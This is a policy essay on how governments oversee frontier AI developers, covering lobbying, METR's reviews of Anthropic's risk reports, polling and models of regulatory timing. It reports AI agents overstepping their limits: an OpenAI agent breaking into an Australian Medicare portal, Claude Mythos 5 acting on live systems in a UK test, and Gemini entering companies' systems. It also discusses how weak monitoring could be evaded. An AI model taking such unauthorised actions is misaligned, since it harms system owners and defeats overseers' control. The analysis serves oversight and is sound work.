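The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They removed form letters and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand, and controlled for comment length when comparing commenters.

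A business comment of typical length had about four citations, mostly to websites. A comment of the same length from a university had 2.4 times as many, and one from a civil society group had 2.3 times as many. Comments from trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, had 1.7 times as many and relied much more on legal sources. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses.

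This finding counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. It is consistent with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. Tran and colleagues add that the companies' limited citations fit poorly with their own calls for evidence-based policy.

However, citation counts leave out the information that makes companies most influential. When a developer tells an agency what its unreleased model can do, there is usually nothing to cite, because nobody else has tested the model. A cited website can also be anything from a news story to a detailed technical report. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and a few organisations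 of several kinds did most of the self-citing. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the requests have not led to a rule.

Public comments reveal even less about private meetings, because they contain only what a company is willing to publish. If a company supports safety testing in its comment but privately tells an official that every practical version of the test is unworkable, only the support enters the public record. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One of their European experts said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. Such a register shows who got meetings, but not which arguments persuaded officials.

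### What METR learned at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. It judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It also gave METR a fuller internal version of the report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

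The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, a Senate aide who read all of the public report would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how monitoring failed could help someone evade it.

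Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The veto right seems to have done no harm here, but officials might never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. The terms were also better, since Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic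 had made redactions and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

Anthropic redacted a great deal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety. But Mowshowitz reports METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Congress can therefore read METR's conclusions but not all the reasons for them.

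METR's two reviews are also less reassuring together than separately, because the October conclusion depended mostly on the models' limited abilities, and METR estimated that those abilities were growing about twice as fast as before.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, without the safeguards of a public model. The agent read public and non-public files and created a small file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed any patient's records.

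Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show who knew about the OpenAI Medicare breach and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at the agency that runs the portal |

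OpenAI discovered the breach in August while searching billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

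OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because an agency that receives many false alarms will stop reading them. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within four days of seeing the email, including a weekend. A preliminary warning in August would have let it start about a month earlier. In the meantime, anyone else who found the weakness could presumably have used it.

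The delays occurred at three stages. OpenAI was not watching its agent closely enough to notice the break-in, and the government's own defences also failed to detect it. OpenAI then took four weeks to report it, and the government was slow to pass the news upwards. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in reporting.

This case is unusual mainly because so many of the documents are public. OpenAI kept the Medicare breach to itself for a month. After the breach became public, the Australian government set up a taskforce, which is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. Information Age reports that the affair has given the government another reason to introduce an AI safety bill in 2027. Mynavi News reports that Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission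 during a safety test in May.

### What governments can find out for themselves

Britain and the United States set up institutes in 2023 to test frontier models. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and started much smaller, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million for 2024.

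These early budgets are a poor guide to what the institutes spend now, but they give a sense of scale. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $10 million about every 50 minutes. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a government does not need to match that revenue, but it has to hire specialists who could earn much more at the companies they examine.

Access may be the tighter limit. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, as are the federal reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The government seemed surprised by Fable 5 that month, which suggests that the arrangement was not working well. The European Commission has stronger rights, since it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

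Britain provides the best evidence that a government can learn something important about frontier AI without relying on a company's account. The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it access to the internet. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems. The institute reported this itself on 4 August, as Anthropic acknowledges, so officials did not have to wait for the developer to find the incident in its own records. The institute still needed Anthropic's cooperation, because only Anthropic could supply the model without its safeguards. The test also shows that this kind of work is dangerous, since a government evaluator gave the model the access it used to act on other people's computers.

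Testing a model also reveals little about what other copies of it are doing inside the company. Australia had an AI Safety Institute when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Better tests of OpenAI's public models would probably not have uncovered the breach, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of an internal test.

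## What does the public hear about AI, and does public opinion restrain the companies?

Very few voters will read a developer's risk report. Most people learn about frontier AI from news stories, advertisements and their own use of chatbots, and AI companies supply or pay for a large part of all three.

### What the news repeats

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues how technology companies influence AI policy and which arguments they use. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories, and combined their notes with older research on tobacco, oil and medicines. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and "playing victim".

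They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set they had already collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately, marked every mechanism they recognised, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

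Forty-nine articles also included an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as the danger of losing an "AI race", were next, followed by arguments about competitiveness, in 12. Only seven articles complained of inconsistent rules. That is now the companies' main argument for overriding American state laws, but the sample ends before Congress took up the moratorium.

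The figure of 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is. The researchers chose the first 25 articles because they concerned capture, and this made a large difference, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of them but in 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. The researchers also counted lobbying or a private meeting as a mechanism of capture whatever came of it, whereas Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that policy moved against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues accept that their study is descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture or its effects.

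News articles are also poor evidence of the most effective kind of influence, because reporters cannot describe meetings that nobody disclosed. They are better evidence of which arguments reach readers. But when Reuters quotes an executive complaining about red tape, it is not endorsing the complaint, and an official who worries about competitiveness may have reached that view independently of industry.

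Companies are quoted far more than their critics. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which companies were by far the most frequent source and no civil society group or campaigner was in the top 25. A 2024 study of *The New York Times* found that 67 per cent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. The newspaper tended to present people from the industry as experts and the others as sceptics. Part of this gap exists because a story about a new model will naturally quote the company that built it. Being quoted also does not guarantee good publicity, as executives found when they talked about mass unemployment throughout 2026.

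### What the advertisements leave out

Companies can also pay to reach the public directly. Meta ran a multimillion-dollar campaign presenting data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, says it has more than 500,000 supporters. The newsletter Transformer reported that the group had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. People who click on an advertisement may well agree with it, but the number of supporters mostly reflects the group's budget, because free-riding normally stops that many people from organising themselves and here a donor paid to organise them.

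Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, offers some evidence on how well pro-industry messages work. It found that 62 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, more than opposed a nuclear power plant. The respondents then judged six common complaints about data centres and read six arguments in favour of them. The most persuasive argument, that data centres bring in billions in local tax revenue, convinced 42 per cent at least somewhat. Afterwards 58 per cent were still opposed, a change about the size of the survey's margin of error. However, reading a few sentences once is much weaker exposure than months of television advertising.

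If arguments for AI persuade so few people, AI-funded groups have reason to campaign on other issues. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes an early ad from Leading the Future's network supporting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned "promoting American technology investment" to beat China, but did not mention AI directly. Viewers would not learn from it that the sponsors wanted to limit state AI laws. Such ads can affect who is elected to Congress without changing voters' opinions of AI.

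The industry's opponents advertised more openly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of about $60 million. For 2020 to 2024, the group had found two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and its count includes advertisements that only tie an opponent to Elon Musk. The advertisements usually focused on the cost of living and corruption, though a few warned about AI's dangers. So in 2026 voters heard a lot about billionaires and data centres, but probably very little about how AI models are tested.

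### Companies that warn about their own product

Critics often compare AI companies with tobacco companies. Birhane and colleagues note that the tobacco industry manipulated information, sought preemption (laws that override stricter ones) and offered weak policies in place of strong ones. AI companies have also asked for preemption and signed a voluntary accord. The comparison is closest on harm to children. Weigel wrote in 2025 that, for Democrats, campaigning against chatbots that give children dangerous advice felt like taking on Big Tobacco in the 1990s.

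Unlike tobacco companies, which spent decades disputing that cigarettes caused cancer, several AI developers say that their product might kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Executives have since called for steps to slow AI down. President Trump, however, has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

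One view is that these warnings are a form of promotion. The AI Now Institute argues that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful, which can appeal to investors and military leaders. Talk of a distant disaster may also draw attention away from harm that a company is doing today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether it does in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

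On the other reading, executives give these warnings because they believe them. People with no model to sell have said much the same, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The warnings have also reduced public goodwill toward the companies. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily's view that executives' talk of job losses and other risks reinforced public anxiety. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia made the warnings part of his case against the industry, saying after his re-election that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning of extinction. The warnings have failed as advertising to voters, but they may have worked better on investors, since Anthropic's shares soared on the day Amodei repeated his.

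An executive can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from warning about it, so arguments about motives may never be settled. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check anything in a warning. A prediction that AI may one day escape human control commits a company to nothing. Anthropic's account of how its own models broke into other organisations' systems exposed the company to more scrutiny, because it gave legislators and lawyers specific failures to ask about. Whatever their motive, the warnings have also weakened the companies' case against regulation, because it is awkward to tell Congress that a product might end civilisation and then argue against regulating it.

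### Support is not knowledge

Americans have favoured AI rules for some time. Gold cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In November 2025 the Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In autumn 2026 about seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac University that they would prefer a candidate who supported stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

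The wording of the questions probably helps produce such large majorities. Quinnipiac's analyst, Tim Malloy, described the choice as one between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who is "more go, go, go", and few people would pick the second. Gallup did present slower progress as the trade-off for safety, but the "rules" in its question could mean anything from a password standard to a licence.

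Respondents can answer these questions without knowing what an audit involves, and many have little experience of the technology. In Puck's survey, 54 per cent said they used AI rarely or never. Among those who used it at all, 56 per cent had used Google's Gemini in the past week and 9 per cent had used Anthropic's Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe learns little about what an AI agent can do when it works alone for a day. The theory of rational ignorance predicts that the public will be poorly informed in this way.

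People's fears are more specific than their policy preferences. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, which The Pulse of NH reported, asked how likely various consequences of AI were.

| Possible consequence of AI's growth | Adults who call it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
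| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of adults see a high risk of extinction from AI, which is a remarkable share but the smallest for any risk on the list. Among Democrats the share is 40 per cent, against 24 per cent among Republicans. Fear of hacking is common in both parties. It is also the fear closest to what frontier safety laws address, and models had carried out several well-publicised break-ins by then.

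An older survey appears to show that concern about the most extreme dangers of AI has fallen. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe to find groups ready to take civic action on AI. Only 36 per cent were worried about humans losing control of AI, down from 67 per cent two years earlier. The fall is so large that part of it may come from differences in the two surveys' questions or respondents. The Seismic survey also seems to date from 2025, before incidents made loss of control a news story.

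### Did AI decide votes in November?

A voter can support regulation and still choose candidates for other reasons. Polls taken around the midterms differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters, depending on how the question was asked.

| Poll | Question | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely voters, June 2026 | The single biggest issue facing the country | AI 1%, cost of living 29% | Puck |
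| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much data centres mattered to your vote for Congress | "Crucial" 23%, "major" 33% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Cygnal poll after the election | What drove your vote | AI 1%, the lowest of the options | Mills |

The NBC result is the best evidence that AI moved votes, but reports differ on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as being about data centres, while Lau and colleagues describe it as being about AI and data centres. Voters thinking of electricity bills and voters thinking of a rogue AI model might both have called the issue a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this may not be independent confirmation.

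Voters could call any number of issues major. Roughly nine in ten did so for the cost of living, and about as many for government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). The 56 per cent who did so for AI is low by comparison. When voters had to choose the single most important issue in the exit poll, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Cygnal, which found AI in last place, is a Republican firm, but its result matches Puck's from five months earlier.

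A small number of voters can still decide a close race. If the 1 per cent of voters who care most about AI all switched sides, the margin between two candidates would change by two points. If one in twenty of the 56 per cent switched because of AI, the margin would change by more than five points. Neither poll measured how many people switched. Someone who had already decided to vote against the Republicans because of petrol prices could truthfully add that they also disliked data centres.

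Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Miller and colleagues give more weight to AI, noting that Democrats who attacked data centres won in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many of them. But only 38 per cent of voters approved of President Trump, prices were high and most people thought the war with Iran was a mistake, so Democrats had many other reasons to do well.

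The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) uses an August survey of 1,000 adults to try to separate these influences. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. A link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. However, Trump had loudly praised data centres, and some people may have turned against them because they already opposed him. Hashim's conclusion looks right for Congress, though AI may have made a heavy Republican defeat slightly worse.

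### A test of Culpepper's claim

Culpepper argued that business loses power over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. Data centres are a good test, because public attention to them grew quickly. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition rose from 49 per cent in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61 per cent by the summer.

Politicians shifted with public opinion. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* study which found that online posts about data centres by candidates in both parties went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had predicted that his state would be the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new permits. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, imposed new conditions on projects he had once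 welcomed. Both acted before the November election, which suggests that fear of the voters was enough to make them change course.

On election day, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by Mills. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval procedures. The results are therefore weaker evidence of national opinion, but they are still very lopsided for an industry with so much money.

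The claim fits frontier safety less well. Organised opposition defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, even though hardly any voters were choosing candidates for their views on AI. But New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provisions in negotiations that few voters can have followed. Low public attention gave the companies an opportunity in both cases, but they succeeded only in New York.

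Events since the election fit Culpepper's argument better, though they have another possible explanation. Lori Trahan dropped the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state laws after the election, perhaps in response to public anger, or perhaps because she needed fewer Republican votes. If public anger is driving the change, the Republicans who kept their seats should also become stricter about AI. Lau and colleagues report one early sign of this, a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, as a co-chair. However, joining a caucus carries less political risk than voting against the president.

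### From electricity bills to catastrophic risk

People who oppose data centres do so mostly for local reasons. When The Conversation's survey asked opponents why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Puck's figures also suggest that AI itself is a smaller part of the objection, since 53 per cent opposed a data centre for searches and video streaming, only nine points fewer than opposed one for AI.

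A British experiment by the Social Change Lab found a similar pattern. In March 2026, it had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. British readers may differ from American voters, but the order is consistent with the concerns people raise at town hall meetings about data centres.

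Each of these worries can be addressed without regulating frontier models. Towns can ban data centres. Congress can protect children by restricting chatbots, and in Puck's survey 68 per cent supported barring under-16s from AI altogether. Worries about jobs are harder to address, and Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, admitted to *Newsweek*'s audience that his side does not yet have a strong set of answers. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers bills on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass, because both parties support them. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the technology writer Casey Newton fears a repeat of the backlash against social media after 2016, which lasted for years without producing meaningful regulation from Congress.

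Public anger could still help supporters of frontier regulation. Voters who are angry about AI in general seldom say what policies they want, which leaves room for legislators with specific proposals, much as the thalidomide scandal gave Senator Kefauver's drug bill a chance to pass. This may be starting to happen with AI. House Democrats who lead committees have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. That forecast is bold, because the president could veto the bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

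If such a law passes, public opinion will have done more to get it onto the agenda than to determine what it says. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending, as NDTV Profit reports. That fear gives a senator a strong reason to vote for a bill presented as an AI safety bill, but much less reason to care who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor may see, or how the bill defines a frontier model. The companies will still be lobbying when Congress settles those details, and very few of the people who voted against a data centre will be following the process.

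## Can governments learn to regulate AI before the industry is too powerful?

Legislators who write a federal AI law in 2027 will know more about what can go wrong than California's did in 2024, because several models have since broken into other organisations' computers. They will also face much richer companies. Callander argues that the two changes are connected, and that regulation is therefore a race:

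1. A new technology's harms appear mostly when people use it, so officials learn about them by letting people use it.
2. Use makes the industry grow.
3. As the industry grows, it gains money, employees and customers, and with them political power.
4. It uses that power to stop rules it dislikes.
5. By the time officials know which rule they need, they may no longer be able to impose it.

Nobody is sure what the right rule for AI is, so a government can't simply pass it while the industry is small. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a warning, since its companies used their high market values to fund the largest political contributions of the 2024 American elections. But his chapter is a short argument without a formal model or data, and its conclusion depends on how quickly each step happens.

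### Slow adoption or fast adoption?

Economists disagree about how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, even before they consider politics. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for going slowly. In their model a new technology raises growth but may bring a disaster, after which some of the industries using it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the odds of a disaster start at *o*, then after *t* quiet years they are

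*o* × e^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability and *λ* = 0.05. The probability then falls to 13 per cent after ten quiet years, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40.

That is slow, so adoption should be slow too. In their example, adoption across all industries should take about 40 years for a technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years for one that adds 1.8 points. The better technology should spread more slowly because its harms grow along with its abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with a long and very prosperous future. Companies left alone would adopt much faster, since they bear only part of the damage.

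Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain these illustrative numbers are. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that the chance of noticing a harm rises with use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without using the technology.

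Here is an invented case that follows Gans's model. A technology would bring $10 billion a year in benefits if the whole country used it, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it would also do $35 billion a year in harm. The expected harm is $10.5 billion a year, so a government that could never learn more should reject it. But if the technology is harmful, full use in the first year would certainly reveal the harm, and use by half the country would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. The table shows the expected gain over two years.

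| Use in the first year | If the country can withdraw the technology | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $6.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Half the country | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

With full use, the country's expected loss in the first year is half a billion dollars. If it can withdraw a harmful technology, it then has a 70 per cent chance of gaining a safe $10 billion in the second year and loses nothing otherwise, so full use is well worth trying. If it cannot, it faces the same expected loss again in the second year, and a partial trial is better. Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that caution is right when adoption is irreversible and learning does not depend on use.

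Whether governments can learn to regulate frontier AI in time depends on the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and found that it would attack live systems. The testing required computing power and access to the model, but did not depend on customers using it. Job losses are much harder to study that way. Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. The US government got Fable 5 withdrawn, but it could not have recalled a model whose weights were already public. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that anyone can copy such files in seconds.

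In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose that a regulator either approve a product or require a trial on a limited number of users before deciding whether to allow a full release. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman recommending a different approach, to "ship product and learn". Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products on a limited number of users since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have copied it. Gans, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause. A small trial would teach officials something without making the industry much richer, which is what regulators need in the race Callander describes. But trials work only for harms that show up among a few thousand people, and only if the regulator can refuse the full release. No American law gives anyone that power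 over frontier models.

### Adding politics

Gans treats reversibility as a fixed property of the technology, but in Callander's argument it declines as the industry grows. A country may begin in the middle column of the table, where it can withdraw a harmful product, and end up in the right-hand column because the companies have become strong enough to block a withdrawal.

Another invented example shows when this matters. Suppose the industry's political power starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the government loses control when it reaches 8. That takes three years, but the government needs four to learn what to regulate. Now suppose the government encourages faster adoption, as Gans might suggest. It then learns in two and a half years, but the industry's power doubles every eight months and reaches 8 in two years, so the government still loses control before it learns what to regulate.

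| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know what to do after | 4 years | 2 years 6 months |
| Industry's power by then | 16 | about 13.5 |
| Control lost, if the limit is 8 | after 3 years | after 2 years |
| Control lost, if the limit is 32 | after 5 years | after 3 years 4 months |

With a limit of 8, the government loses both races. If the legislature has already given an agency its own authority, the industry needs more power to stop it, and the limit might rise to 32, in which case the government wins both.

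Faster adoption is slightly better for the government here, because it cuts the learning time by more than a third and the doubling time by exactly a third. If the limit were 15, the government would succeed with faster adoption but fail without it. But if faster adoption had cut the learning time only to three years, the industry's power would have reached about 23 by then, and slower adoption would have been better for the government. So once politics is included, Gans's advice holds only if wider use speeds up learning by more than it speeds up the growth of power.

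If the dominant technical approach later proves dangerous, a government may also find that no substitute has been developed. Callander expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that suit their own approach, and newcomers to copy that approach so that nobody can use the standards against them. Gans has a similar worry about market pressures and would fund neglected designs. It is hard to tell whether politics has narrowed the range of AI designs, because developers would also copy one another's methods if those methods worked best.

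### How fast is the industry's power growing?

Revenue has grown far faster than in the example. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's figures up to June 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the figure for the third quarter.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
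| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |

According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, quarterly revenue rose 86-fold between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. That is a doubling every three months or so. Growth then slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, which would still double revenue in under six months. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in September, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports, up from just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. (The often-quoted figure of $70 billion came from investors who misapplied Anthropic's way of counting.)

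The workforce has grown much more slowly. Anthropic's grew a little over fivefold in the same period, to about 5,300 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Because AI does so much of their work, these companies can become very rich without gaining many employees who vote.

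Lobbying lies somewhere in between. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on it has doubled roughly every eight months since 2023, matching the faster case in the example. But spending measures effort, and the industry's results have not improved nearly as fast. Congress still has not passed a ceiling on state AI laws, and voters have turned against data centres. The industry may not be gaining power at all, because it is becoming less popular as it gets richer.

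Koonin thinks that doctors, farmers, programmers and teachers will gain so much from AI that no administration could restrain its development for long. OpenAI says more than two million businesses use its products, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Koonin's argument is strong against a long halt to development but much weaker against audits or incident reports, because a hospital that relies on a model has good reason to want it checked.

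### Laws take years and models take months

The first binding rules for frontier developers took between a year and a half and almost three years to arrive, depending on when you start counting.

| Rules | Starting point | Duties begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passage by the legislature, June 2025 | January 2027 | About 19 months |
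| EU rules for general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 months, and 12 more before the Commission could impose fines |

While California was working on its law, OpenAI alone released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. By October 2026, RAISE was still not in force, and Mowshowitz was comparing customers' reactions to Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

The laws can still be useful as AI changes, because a duty to publish a report with every new frontier model also covers models released years later. Their numbers and definitions are more likely to become outdated, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below. A legislature that expects to be slow can let an agency raise or lower those numbers, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

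Slow lawmaking also makes a freeze on state laws riskier. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI bill died after White House opposition, objected in December 2026 to a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft of the federal bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith reports. A three-year freeze that began at the end of 2023 would only now be ending, and Anthropic earned about 800 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2023. A freeze would do less harm if Congress acted quickly during it, but Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one. Matt Schruers, who speaks for technology companies, expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

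### When speed helps the government

Fast progress can also produce the evidence sooner. The break-ins of 2026 happened while only a few frontier safety laws existed and the companies were still asking Congress for the law they wanted most. In the invented example, if officials learned from an incident in two years what would otherwise have taken them four, they would win even with the limit at 8.

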